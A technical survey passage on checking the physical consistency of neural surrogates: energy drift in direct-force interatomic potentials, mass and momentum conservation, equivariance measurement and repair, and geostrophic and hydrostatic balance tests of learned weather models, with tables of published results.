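Bigi and colleagues applied the tests to four direct-force networks simulating liquid water. They trained two of them, PET-NC and SOAP-BPNN-NC, on water. Both are direct-force versions of existing designs. The other two, ORB and Equiformer, are general-purpose models. Along the closed path, one water molecule rotated and deformed while all others stayed fixed.

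| Network | λ | Work around the loop (meV) | Heating in a constant-energy simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET-NC | 0.004 | 132 | about 7 degrees per picosecond |
| ORB | 0.015 | 15 | about 70 degrees per picosecond |
| Equiformer | 0.017 | −241 | similar to PET-NC |
| SOAP-BPNN-NC | 0.032 | −410 | far more than the others |

Networks that compute forces by differentiating an energy did no net work around the loop, to within rounding error, and their simulations did not heat up. The direct networks all failed, but the tests rank them differently. Of these, ORB did the least work around the loop, but its simulation heated ten times as fast as PET-NC's. A single loop is an arbitrary path, and gains on one part of it can cancel losses on another. Ranking the networks by λ correctly places the best and worst but puts Equiformer next to ORB, although Equiformer's simulation heated far less. The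 comparison is also imperfect, because ORB's training data did not include this water dataset and the loop test used a larger version of Equiformer. Bigi and colleagues consider the drift in a simulation more relevant than the loop, which seems right if the network is meant for simulations. λ and the loop test help to find out why a simulation drifts.

The overall λ can also hide where the problem lies. When Bigi and colleagues computed it for separate pairs of atoms, λ approached 1 at large distances. Forces between distant atoms are small and add little to the total, but they govern slow collective movements, which researchers often want to simulate.

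PET-NC's test error gave little warning that it would heat the water it simulated. Its average force error was 24.8 meV per ångström, less than a third higher than the 19.4 for the version that computes forces by differentiating an energy. That version kept a stable temperature, while water simulated with PET-NC would warm by 70 degrees in ten picoseconds.

A thermostat, which adds or removes kinetic energy to hold a simulation at a set temperature, can hide the failure. With a thermostat that adjusts all velocities together, ORB's average temperature was within about one degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. A thermostat that acts on each atom separately fixed the imbalance, but at the strength required it slowed diffusion in PET-NC's water by a factor of about five. Rescaling the velocities at every step to keep the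 total energy constant also left different elements at different temperatures. This correction guarantees that the total energy passes the conservation test, so the tester should compare the temperatures of the elements instead.

Bigi and colleagues' remedy combines both kinds of force in one network. The simulation uses the fast direct forces at every step and applies a correction from the conservative forces every eighth step. It ran about 20% slower than with direct forces alone, and its results were essentially indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation. Correcting only every sixteenth step made the simulation unstable. A network that first learned direct forces and then switched to computing forces by differentiating its energy also reached full accuracy in about a third of the usual training time.

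Newer models show the same division. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested 64 pretrained force models and converted each deviation into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means no deviation. The next table lists two pairs of closely related models. The reciprocity test moves one coordinate and measures the force along another, then swaps the two.

| Model | How it obtains forces | Bond-stretch score | Reciprocity score | Time-reversal score |
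|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN, small | Differentiates an energy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| eSEN, small | Predicts them directly | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| ORB-v3 | Differentiates an energy | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| ORB-v3 | Predicts them directly | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

ORB-v3's direct version had the best bond-stretch score among the direct models. Hänseroth and Dreßler take this as evidence that training can teach part of energy conservation without a built-in constraint. That part is small, and the bond-stretch test is the easier one to pass because it ignores sideways forces.

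Differentiating an energy should guarantee symmetry, so the conservative ORB-v3 score of 0.42 needs a different explanation. Possible causes are rounding error from 32-bit arithmetic in the test and an energy function with jumps or kinks. Many networks consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so the energy can change abruptly when one atom replaces another on the list. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Design*, made this selection gradual so that the energy would have a well-defined slope everywhere. Models that are conservative by design therefore need testing too, though many pass. *MolCryst-MLIPs* (2026) reports cumulative energy drift in the 10⁻⁷ range over 25 picoseconds for nine force models of molecular crystals.

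### Mass and momentum

Total mass is easier to test than energy because it is a plain sum over the grid, but a mass error can also affect other measures. Huang and Greenberg predicted waves in a closed basin of shallow water. After one simulated hour, an unconstrained convolutional network had a mass error of 11.7 and an energy error of 45,939, in the units of their paper. With the average change in water height subtracted, the same design had errors of 0.06 and 128. In the four networks with the largest mass errors, the energy error was between 3,800 and 3,950 times the mass error. We would expect this if most of the excess energy were the potential energy of the excess water, in which case the energy error is not independent evidence of a second failure.

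A network can conserve total mass and still make bad predictions, because enormous peaks and troughs can average to the correct water level. At 25 hours, rollouts from six of the eight networks had diverged to infinity, including one with the mass constraint. Another network, with both the mass constraint and equivariance to rotations, had a normalised error of 1,743. Only the network that combined the mass constraint with equivariance to both rotations and reflections stayed accurate, with an error of 0.14.

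The basin's walls push back on the water and reverse the waves, so the water's momentum is not conserved. Huang and Greenberg therefore tested momentum conservation on decaying turbulence in an incompressible fluid, where the average velocity should stay constant. Only the networks with a built-in momentum constraint kept it constant, so equivariance to rotations and reflections was not enough.

Noether's theorem derives conservation laws from symmetries, but only for motion that follows from an energy function or a similar quantity. A network that maps one velocity field to the next need not have such a quantity, so its symmetries don't guarantee conservation. A force model that differentiates an energy V does have one. If moving all atoms by the same amount leaves V unchanged, the slopes of V with respect to the positions add up to zero. The forces therefore add up to zero too, and total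 momentum stays constant. A direct-force model has no such guarantee, even if moving all the atoms together leaves its forces unchanged. The test is to add up the predicted forces. ORB and the direct models of Bigi and colleagues subtract any net force from their predictions, so they pass by construction.

A simulation can lose momentum even when each model in it conserves momentum. To save time, some researchers use an accurate model for important atoms and a faster, less accurate one for the rest. Suppose two atoms repel each other with a force of 1 in the fast model and 1.2 in the accurate one. If the force on one atom comes from the fast model and the force on the other from the accurate model, the forces are 1 and −1.2, and the pair accelerates with no outside force acting on it. Immel, Drautz and Sutmann (2025), in *Conservative adaptive-precision interatomic potentials*, found that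 mixing forces in this way violated both energy and momentum conservation in a simulation of 20,100 tungsten atoms. They instead mixed the two models' energies and differentiated the result to get the forces. This conserves both quantities if the mixing depends only on distances between atoms. If it depends on where the atoms are in the simulation box, energy is still conserved but momentum is not, because moving all the atoms together changes the energy.

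### Penalties, built-in constraints or neither

Adding a penalty to the training loss is the easiest way to encourage conservation, but the penalty acts on errors that are tiny at each step. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (Yadav, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared a penalty with a built-in constraint for a mixture of two substances that separate over time. The constrained network shifts every prediction by a constant so that its average composition equals that of the input, which kept the average fixed to machine precision. The network with only the penalty drifted steadily, and by the end of the rollout a 50:50 mixture had become 47.5:52.5.

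In the variable that the network predicts, this is a shift of 0.05 over roughly 2,000 steps, or about 0.000025 per step. The penalty squares that number, giving less than one billionth, so it did almost nothing to discourage the shift during training. Over the same rollout, the share of variation that the penalised network explained fell almost to zero, while the constrained network's share stayed above 0.8. The change in composition cannot directly account for this difference, because in a field whose values lie mostly near −1 and 1, moving every value by 0.05 would lower the share by less than one percentage point. The constraint may have kept the network's inputs closer to its training data, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

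Huang and Greenberg separated the effects of conservation and symmetry by training nine versions of a network, all with the same number of weights. The table gives their normalised velocity errors after 60 seconds of decaying turbulence.

| Built-in conservation | No rotation or reflection symmetry | Rotations | Rotations and reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32 | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Momentum | 2.16 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
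| Mass and momentum | 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

Symmetry helped more than conservation, and combining them worked best. Adding momentum conservation alone to networks that were already equivariant made almost no difference. Training the unconstrained network on rotated and reflected copies of the data reduced its error from 3.32 to 1.59, so it gained much of the benefit of symmetry without having it built in. The errors are large because the flow is chaotic. The fully constrained network best reproduced how energy was distributed between large and small eddies, even after the predicted eddies had lost all correlation with the reference. Its advantage persisted with larger networks and with more training data. It also predicted real ocean currents better. Its correlation was 0.45 after 12 hours, compared with 0.01 for the unconstrained network, but fell to 0.11 after 120 hours.

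The argument for leaving physical constraints out of a network is that it then runs faster and scales more easily. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 730 million weights without built-in rotation symmetry and matched the best constrained models on standard benchmarks. They still kept energy conservation, by first training the network to predict forces directly and then training it on forces computed by differentiating its predicted energy. Rotated copies of the data can teach a network rotation symmetry, but no similar set of copies can teach it energy conservation, which is a relation between the slopes of the forces and not between inputs.

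More accurate direct forces reduce the problem. If the force error never exceeds ε, the false work around a closed path of length L is at most εL. The swirling force, with an error of 0.1 over a path of length 2π, reaches this limit. A small ε may be harmless when the task is to find a nearby stable arrangement of atoms, and Hänseroth and Dreßler consider direct forces a reasonable choice for screening large numbers of materials. But a long simulation can repeat this energy gain many times. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues found that direct models with equal or better test error often gave worse results in use, and they recommend direct forces mainly for the first stage of training or in combination with conservative ones.

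Built-in constraints also have limits. Yadav and colleagues' shift works for any quantity that is a weighted sum of the predicted values, such as total mass. Energy usually depends on squares or more complicated functions of those values, which in general have no equally simple correction. The shift also corrects only the total. If the network wrongly creates a droplet in one corner, the shift removes the same amount of material in a thin layer across the whole domain, and the prediction passes the conservation test despite the false droplet.

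## Testing symmetries

If a designer builds a symmetry into a network, the network satisfies it up to rounding error. Many large surrogates have no such constraint, so we have to measure how closely they satisfy the symmetry. We run the network f on an input x and on a transformed copy Tx, then compare f(Tx) with the transformed prediction Tf(x). The equivariance error is the size of the difference, averaged over inputs and over a group of transformations, such as all rotations. Like other metamorphic tests, this one needs no reference solution, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a network that always predicts zero passes.

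We can also undo the transformation on each prediction to get T⁻¹f(Tx), which is the same for every T if the network is equivariant. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measure how far these predictions spread around their average over the group. Unlike a comparison with one chosen orientation, this spread doesn't depend on the input's orientation in the original file.

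### Which transformations to test

Suppose a quantity should be 1 in every orientation, but a network predicts 1 + 0.05cos(4t) when the input is at angle t. Rotating the input by 90 degrees adds 360 degrees to 4t and leaves the prediction unchanged. Starting from t = 0, all four quarter turns give 1.05. A test that compares predictions across 90-degree rotations therefore misses the error, and averaging the four predictions doesn't reduce it. The average prediction over all angles is 1, and the root-mean-square error is 0.05/√2, or about 0.035.

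The test can still miss the broken symmetry after adding the 45-degree rotations. Starting from t = 0, the eight predictions alternate between 1.05 and 0.95, but starting from t = 22.5 degrees, all eight equal 1. Random angles avoid this problem.

Real networks show the same pattern. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) tested image networks with different sets of built-in rotations, turning the input in half-degree steps. The error was zero at each network's built-in angles and positive between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it peaked at 0.04 for a network with sixteen built-in rotations and at 0.51 for one with none. Only quarter turns move every value on a square grid exactly onto another grid point, so other angles require interpolation, which slightly damages the image before the network receives it. Comparing the raw images without a network gave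 an error floor of about 0.0001, far below those peaks.

The average over a group can also hide a few orientations where a network does badly. Patel (2026), in *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics*, applied 1,000 random rotations to a network that predicts fluid flow. Its one-step forecast error rose by 0.7% on average but by 1.4% for the worst rotation, and an untested rotation could be worse. Domina and colleagues' tests included a network that labels points along particle tracks in a detector. Most labels stayed the same under rotation, but a few track segments changed class, and for a detector those segments may matter more than the average.

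### How quickly networks learn rotation symmetry

When the loss is a mean squared error, imperfect symmetry accounts for an exact share of it:

total error = error of the averaged prediction + spread around that average

If the network in the example predicted 1.1 + 0.05cos(4t), its average would be wrong by 0.1. That contributes 0.01 to the mean squared error and the spread contributes 0.00125, so imperfect symmetry accounts for 11% of the total. Taking square roots gives a spread of 0.035 and a total error of 0.106, a ratio of 33%. Papers report both kinds of percentage.

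Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, used the squared version to follow three networks trained on randomly rotated molecules. EScAIP predicts the forces on atoms, Proteína generates protein backbones, and VoxMol removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. The share of the held-out loss due to imperfect symmetry fell to at most 2% within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, after starting at about 80% for VoxMol. The size of the training set made little difference to the number of steps. For EScAIP, the share reached its low point a quarter of the way through the first pass over a training set of 950,000 examples, and during the fourth pass over a set of 500.

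Shen and colleagues attribute this speed to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest was smaller for the symmetry error than for the rest of the error, by a factor of about 1,000 for EScAIP, about 100 for Proteína and about 10 for VoxMol.

Symmetry error's share of the total error later rose to between 5% and 10% for VoxMol and to about 6% for Proteína at its worst noise level. VoxMol's share rose because its symmetry error levelled off or fell slowly while the rest of its error fell faster. But when EScAIP had only 500 or 5,000 training examples, its symmetry error grew late in training.

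Two details limit what these results show about learning symmetries from scratch. All of EScAIP's inner layers are rotation-invariant by design, and its final layer has one list of weights for each of the x, y and z components of the force. The model only has to make these three lists equal to become equivariant. The VoxMol test rotated the cube that holds the molecule only by quarter turns, to avoid interpolation. It would miss an error that varies as cos(4t) with the rotation angle t, because cos(4t) has the same value at every quarter turn.

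### Following symmetry through the layers

Domina and colleagues also measure what kind of symmetry each layer's activations have. For rotations in a plane, the method works like a Fourier series. As the input turns through an angle t, each activation traces a curve, which we can split into a constant, a term in cos t and sin t, a term in cos 2t and sin 2t, and so on. The constant behaves like a scalar, such as energy, and the first-order term like a component of a vector, such as force. In the example, the constant has a mean square of 1 and the fourth-order term has a mean square of 0.00125. The three-dimensional version also separates quantities by whether they change sign when every position is reflected through the origin.

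They applied this to PET, a network for atomic simulations with no built-in rotation symmetry, which they trained on randomly rotated structures. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its outputs behaved like scalars whatever the target. The vector part of the forces then grew suddenly, and the second-order part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes. Inner layers, especially those for pairs of neighbouring atoms, kept components the target did not need, and the final linear layer filtered out most of them. The particle-track network was also mostly scalar inside, but its last layers added some dependence on orientation.

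In the trained PET, the median ratio of equivariance error to prediction error was 10% for energy, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for directly predicted stress. Squaring these ratios gives very roughly 1%, 10% and 7%, so PET's forces were much less symmetric than EScAIP's.

The layer measure also explained two failures. PET made no progress for about 120 passes on a target that changed sign under reflection, until components with that symmetry appeared in its inner layers. It also never learned the eighth-order part of a molecule's electron density in 2,000 passes. It predicted values close to zero instead, which lowered its equivariance error. Giving the network input features up to fourth order solved this problem, but features up to second order did not. An equivariance test should therefore come with a check that the predictions are about the right size.

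### Whether learning one orientation helps with another

These networks had all trained on rotated copies of their data. Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*, trained fluid surrogates without such copies and asked whether a training update from one orientation also helps with another. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let a be the gradient for a flow x and b the gradient for the transformed flow Tx. A small step that lowers the loss on x changes the loss on Tx in proportion to −a·b. The alignment is therefore

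a·b / (|a| |b|)

The measure is 1 if both flows produce the same update, 0 if learning from one has no effect on predictions for the other, and negative if it makes them worse. In the actual measurement, the products also account for how strongly each weight change affects the predictions.

The two surrogates were a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts the field into patches and passes information between them. Both learned to treat shifted flows alike, with a median error of about 1% or less, even though the starting positions of some training flows were unevenly distributed. Alignment was positive across the shifts.

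The result was very different for rotations and reflections of viscous flow in a square. The equations allow all eight symmetries of the square. Both networks handled the identity, the half turn and the two diagonal reflections, which were the only symmetries of the starting flows in the training data. On the quarter turns and the other two reflections, their squared error was nearly 10,000 times as large and alignment was close to zero. Alignment had been similar for all eight transformations at the start of training, but the two groups soon separated.

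Amarel and colleagues conclude that symmetry emerges when training updates carry over between orientations. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't show which causes which. A network that has never trained on a quarter-turned flow makes large, unfamiliar errors on it, and those errors alone could make its gradients there unrelated to those for the original flow. Error and gradient alignment also don't fully match. For the vision transformer on viscous flow, the error under shifts rose and fell in bands, while alignment decreased with distance.

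### Why a symmetric output can have several mechanisms behind it

A network could have four groups of hidden units, each responding only to flows in one of four orientations. If the groups are exact rotated copies of one another, the output is perfectly equivariant under quarter turns. But training on a new example in one orientation changes only one group, so the network learns nothing about the other three orientations and its symmetry breaks. Before that update, no test of the outputs can distinguish it from a network that uses the same weights for every orientation. Gradient alignment between orientations can distinguish them, because it is 0 in the four-group network and 1 in a network whose architecture enforces the symmetry.

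*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an exactly equivariant network must be equivariant layer by layer. In a typical case, transforming the input swaps hidden units with one another, possibly with a change of sign. The four-group network fits this description because rotating the flow by a quarter turn moves each group's activity to the next group. The theorem therefore allows the groups to be four copies of one mechanism but rules out four unrelated mechanisms that happen to agree.

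The theorem's main condition is that, ignoring inactive and duplicate units, two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by such a rearrangement of units. Mathematicians have proved this for several smooth activation functions, but it remains an open problem for ReLU, a very common one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem also requires exact equivariance, which networks trained on data rarely reach.

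### Testing layers whose transformation is unknown

To test an inner layer directly, we need to know how its activations should change when the input rotates. Shen and colleagues compared VoxMol's activations for a rotated molecule with a rotated copy of its activations for the original. The median cosine similarity was 0.6, no higher than between different molecules, so they concluded that the layer is not equivariant. But this comparison could miss equivariance if a rotation also rearranges the hidden units, as the theorem allows.

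Schlesinger and colleagues avoid having to specify the transformation. If a layer is equivariant, its activations for x and for Tx determine each other exactly, whatever rule connects them. They express this with normalised mutual information, which is 1 when each set of activations fixes the other and 0 when they are independent:

2 × shared information / (information in the first + information in the second)

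The measure was checked on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels. A filter that measures horizontal slopes scored 0.195 for a quarter turn but 1 for a half turn. A half turn only reverses the sign of every slope, and the measure accounts for this without the sign change being specified in advance.

A score of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for equivariance, because a layer keeps all the information whether it passes its input on unchanged or scrambles it reversibly. The measure also fails when almost every input gives different activations, because any pairing then looks perfectly informative. With the raw 16-pixel images, even randomly shuffled pairs scored 1.

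For real networks they therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among many inputs before and after the transformation. CKA is exactly 1 if the transformation rotates or reorders the activations without stretching them. Other changes to the activations can cause a false alarm. Relabelling a filter's outputs, for example, lowered CKA from 1 to 0.04 even though no information was lost. In a test on scattered points, 1 − CKA was 0 for an exactly equivariant network, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained on rotated copies, 0.042 for one trained without them and 0.46 for an untrained one. The exactly equivariant network ranked last on an older measure that assumes a particular transformation of the activations.

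### Good forecasts from an inconsistent rule

Low forecast error in every orientation is weaker evidence of symmetry than it looks. Many surrogates predict the velocity's rate of change, and a separate step multiplies this rate by a short time Δt and adds the product to the current state. The forecast is therefore mostly the current state, and even a badly wrong rate hardly changes it. For this reason, Patel tests the predicted rate separately. The table gives the equivariance error divided by the sum of the sizes of the two predictions being compared.

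| Network | Forecast error, original orientation | Forecast error, rotated | Equivariance error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.01145 | 0.01153 | 0.163 |
| Graph network trained on rotated copies | 0.01152 | 0.01151 | 0.090 |
| Tensor field network (built-in symmetry) | 0.01149 | 0.01149 | 0.0000003 |
| Patel's network (built-in symmetry) | 0.01149 | 0.01149 | 0.00000006 |

The forecasts are almost equally accurate, but an equivariance error of 0.163 corresponds to a gap about a third as large as the predicted rate. Training on rotated copies roughly halved the error.

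Predicting no change gives a forecast error of 0.01222, only slightly higher than any network's. The definition of forecast error implies that the error in the predicted rate is still about 94% of the size of the true rate. The two networks with built-in symmetry are consistent to rounding error but miss most of the flow's motion.

### Repairing a trained network by averaging

Group averaging can make a trained network symmetric without changing its weights. We transform the input in every way the group allows, run the network on each copy, turn the predictions back and average them:

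new prediction = average over T of T⁻¹f(Tx)

If the correct law is equivariant and inputs are equally likely in every orientation, averaging lowers the mean squared error by exactly the spread in the earlier formula. It doesn't reduce the error of a network that is already equivariant, or of the cos(4t) example if we average over quarter turns alone. Averaging requires one run per transformation at every time step, so using the eight symmetries of a square makes a rollout take about eight times as much computation.

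Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, tried this on published surrogates. In the table, an error of 1 is what you would get by predicting the field's average everywhere, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Simulation | Steps ahead | Unmodified | Eight rotations and reflections | One random shift per step | Eight random shifts per step |
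|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled particles in a fluid | 1 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.066 | – |
| Self-propelled particles in a fluid | 10 | 0.938 | 0.594 | 0.803 | – |
| Two reacting chemicals | 1 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.004 | – |
| Two reacting chemicals | 50 | 0.530 | 0.453 | 0.357 | – |
| Turbulent layer between two gases | 1 | 0.142 | – | 0.171 | 0.144 |
| Turbulent layer between two gases | 10 | 0.579 | – | 0.537 | 0.487 |

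A single random shift takes no extra compute, because the network still runs once per step. The shift did not improve the first step, but it improved later ones, probably because errors tied to a position on the grid no longer build up in the same part of the flow. Individual rollouts are still not exactly equivariant.

The guarantee fails when the data favour some orientations. Averaging did not help with a shear flow whose equations and boundaries respected the symmetry but whose starting states did not. Some symmetry groups also have no uniform average. For example, a change of units can multiply a length by any positive number, and no average can weight all those factors equally. Zhou and colleagues tested substitutes for the uniform average on such groups, but networks trained directly on quantities that don't change with the units did as well or better.

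Domina and colleagues propose a repair that requires less computation. It refits only the final linear layer, with a penalty on its equivariance error. The refit takes one pass over the training data, in which the network processes rotated copies of each structure, and adds no computation to later predictions. For PET's stress, it halved the equivariance error while raising the prediction error by less than 1%. The other outputs improved only modestly because training on rotated copies had already removed most of their equivariance error.

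### Whether to build symmetry in

Building in a symmetry is uncontroversial when it adds no computation. Networks for sets of atoms usually ignore the order in which a file lists the atoms, which only requires leaving out the labels for each atom's place in the list. Symmetry under three-dimensional rotation is harder to build in. Shen and colleagues cite reports of equivariant networks that run 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, partly because their code is less optimised. They argue that an unconstrained network may reach a lower error in the same computing time if imperfect symmetry accounts for only a few percent of the loss. Domina and colleagues likewise see growing evidence that exact symmetry is not necessary, and the 730-million-weight force model described earlier matched the best constrained models.

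Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found evidence on the other side in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. Each network's error fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the computation used. The exponent γ was larger for the equivariant networks, and larger still for those that carry higher-order geometric quantities, so their proportional lead grew with scale. This held whether they measured computation in arithmetic operations or in hours on the same hardware, which partly answers the objection about speed.

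The two sides are partly measuring different things. The share of loss from imperfect symmetry measures how much averaging would remove from a trained network, not how well an equivariant network would have learned from the same data. An equivariant network applies what it learns in one orientation to all the others, which can also reduce the error of the averaged prediction. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that averaging their unconstrained network's predictions lowered the error by a constant factor, with quickly diminishing returns, but left γ unchanged. Penalizing asymmetry during training did not match built-in symmetry either. A 2% share is therefore weak evidence against building symmetry in.

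Their comparison is inconclusive, however, because the unconstrained network was a basic design. Ordinary transformers trained unstably on this task, and every model had to fit on a single graphics processor. A stronger unconstrained design might scale better. The case for addressing symmetry is much clearer when training data favour some orientations, as in the viscous flows of Amarel and colleagues. The easiest remedy is to add rotated copies of the training data. In Huang and Greenberg's turbulence experiment, this gave much of the benefit of built-in symmetry, although symmetry alone did not make those networks conserve momentum.

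## Testing physical balances and responses to imposed changes

A forecast can conserve the total mass of the atmosphere and still show a deep low-pressure system with hardly any wind around it. To catch this kind of error, we have to compare the predicted fields with one another. A more demanding test is to change one field during the rollout and check whether the others respond correctly. Learned weather models suit both tests because meteorologists know how temperature, pressure and wind should be related.

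Neural weather models usually predict the weather six hours ahead at a set of pressure levels. They predict temperature, wind, humidity and the geopotential Φ, which is the height of a pressure level multiplied by the strength of gravity. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

### Two balances

Pressure differences push air from high towards low pressure, and the Earth's rotation deflects moving air sideways. In large weather systems away from the equator, the two effects nearly cancel and the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. It gives an eastward wind u and a northward wind v of

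u = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y

v = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x

where x points east, y points north and f measures the strength of the deflection. At 45 degrees north, f is about 0.0001 per second. If the 500-hectopascal level, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, drops by 100 metres over 500 kilometres towards the north, the balanced wind blows from the west at 19 metres per second. At the equator f is zero and the formula breaks down.

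Hydrostatic balance is the vertical counterpart, in which the pressure difference across a layer of air supports the layer's weight. Warm air is less dense, so a warm layer is thicker. Between the 850 and 500 hectopascal levels,

Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R·T·ln(850/500)

where T is the layer's average temperature, slightly adjusted for moisture, and R is the gas constant of dry air. One degree of warming thickens this layer by about 15.5 metres.

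Together, the two balances link temperature to wind. If a layer is warmer in the south than in the north, it is also thicker in the south, so the slope of the pressure levels changes with height, and so does the wind.

### Excess imbalance

The real atmosphere departs from both balances, especially in storms, so a perfect forecast would also have some imbalance. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, therefore compute the forecast's root-mean-square departure from balance and subtract the same quantity for ERA5. This excess imbalance should ideally be zero. The geostrophic version excludes latitudes within 10 degrees of the equator. The table gives the excess after ten days, averaged over forecasts from every day of 2020.

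| Model | Type | Geostrophic excess (m/s) | Hydrostatic excess (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | Physics-based | 0.17 | −1.67 |
| NeuralGCM | Physics solver with neural components | −0.50 | −11.92 |
| Pangu-Weather | Neural network | 1.76 | −12.26 |
| GraphCast | Neural network | 2.08 | −19.45 |
| FuXi | Neural network | 28.79 | −33.63 |

FuXi's winds no longer match its pressures. Its geostrophic excess is 4.90 metres per second after 12 hours, and by day ten it equals the wind speed of a violent storm. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast stay much closer to the reference.

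The negative hydrostatic values mean the forecasts are closer to perfect balance than ERA5 is. Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect the networks smooth away fine detail. The differences are small. Even FuXi's equals the effect of about 0.2 degrees of warming on the layer's thickness. Much of ERA5's hydrostatic imbalance comes from interpolation between levels and from the way it assimilates observations, so a network whose forecasts lack this imbalance may not have lost any real weather.

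Ordinary forecast error is a weak indicator of these problems. Across a year of Pangu-Weather forecasts, the rank correlation between geostrophic imbalance and error in 500-hectopascal geopotential was 0.05 at 12 hours and 0.25 at ten days.

### What smoothing corrects and what it hides

The geostrophic formula calculates wind from the slope of a pressure surface, which amplifies small errors between nearby points. If a forecast gets the height of a pressure level wrong by one metre at one of two points 5 kilometres apart, the computed geostrophic wind at 55 degrees north changes by about 16 metres per second. With the points 62 kilometres apart, the same error changes it by only 1.3 metres per second. A high-resolution model can therefore fail the test because of tiny irregularities in an otherwise very good pressure field.

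This happened to Bris, a network from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute whose stretched grid has points 2.5 kilometres apart over northern Europe and about 31 kilometres apart elsewhere. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) compared it with MEPS, a physics-based model of the same resolution, during the storm Poly in July 2023. They tested geostrophic balance only where the air's acceleration along its path was less than a tenth of the Coriolis effect, because the balance should hold well there.

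Bris had a lower wind error than MEPS, but its winds departed further from geostrophic balance, and the gap grew with the length of the forecast. The researchers then smoothed the output of both models and the analyses, which are the best estimates of the actual weather, by replacing each value with the average over a square of 7 × 7 or 13 × 13 grid points. After this smoothing, the imbalance in Bris was close to that in MEPS and the analyses. The large-scale relation between wind and pressure in Bris was therefore mostly right, and fine-scale noise had caused most of the imbalance. The larger square is 32.5 kilometres wide, close to the grid spacing of the 43 years of global data on which Bris first trained. The high-resolution data used to train Bris covered only 3.3 years.

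Smoothing can't make the raw forecast usable for purposes that depend on local gradients, and it can make a bad forecast look good. Geostrophic balance, like zero divergence, still holds after rescaling, so a forecast that halves every wind and pressure difference can predict a mild storm in place of a violent one and still pass the balance test perfectly.

The core of Poly shows the problem. Close to the centre of a storm, the balance also has to include the centrifugal force, which gives

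u²/r + fu = ∂Φ/∂r

where u is now the wind speed around the centre and r is the distance from it. Pasquini and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the geopotential before applying this formula, which removed the noise. Bris then stayed within about 5 metres per second of balance, while MEPS and the analysis departed from it by up to 15. But the larger departures were realistic. The storm was moving east, which strengthened the wind on its southern side and weakened it on its northern side, and Bris underestimated this asymmetry. In the 30-hour forecast, its strongest winds near the Dutch coast were also at least 10 metres per second too weak. Bris had too little wind energy at scales of 30 to 300 kilometres and too much below 20, so the same forecast was both too smooth and too noisy.

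A balance test needs a measure of how much of the weather's strength remains, such as kinetic energy. In *Learning More Physically Realistic Dynamics in Machine-Learning Based Weather Forecasting*, Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of one network. The first used the common loss that adds up the errors of separate variables. The second used a loss that compares compressed versions of the predicted and true states, which makes it sensitive to how errors in different variables are related. The first version had lower error in long forecasts, but by day ten it had lost 27.2% of its kinetic energy, equivalent to a 15% reduction in wind speed everywhere. Blurring a forecast lowers its average error because a storm predicted in the wrong place counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it should not be. The first version's geostrophic imbalance, measured as a fraction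 of the wind speed, varied over the forecast, while the second version's remained stable at about 1.7% below that of ERA5.

### Inserting correct temperatures

A network can produce balanced output by copying a balanced input, so balanced output does not show that it derives one field from another. We can test the connection by correcting one variable and observing the others. Jule Charney and colleagues did this with a physics-based model in 1969, inserting correct temperatures to see whether the model would recover the winds.

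Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, repeated the experiment with four learned models. Each model ran for 60 days from 1 February 2023. By day 30, its weather no longer resembled the real weather. From then on, the researchers overwrote its temperatures with the correct ones every six hours and left the other variables alone. They compared the error with that of an undisturbed run:

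improvement = 100 × (error without insertion − error with insertion) / error without insertion

Correct temperatures give correct layer thicknesses, which determine the slopes of the pressure levels, and these slopes drive the wind. The next table shows the improvement in eastward wind and geopotential at 500 hectopascals for tests at 2, 14, 40 and 60 degrees north.

| Model | Wind at 2°N | Wind at the other latitudes | Geopotential at all four latitudes |
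|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 52% | 33% or more | 66% to 82% |
| Prithvi WxC | 31% | 44% to 52% | 41% to 68% |
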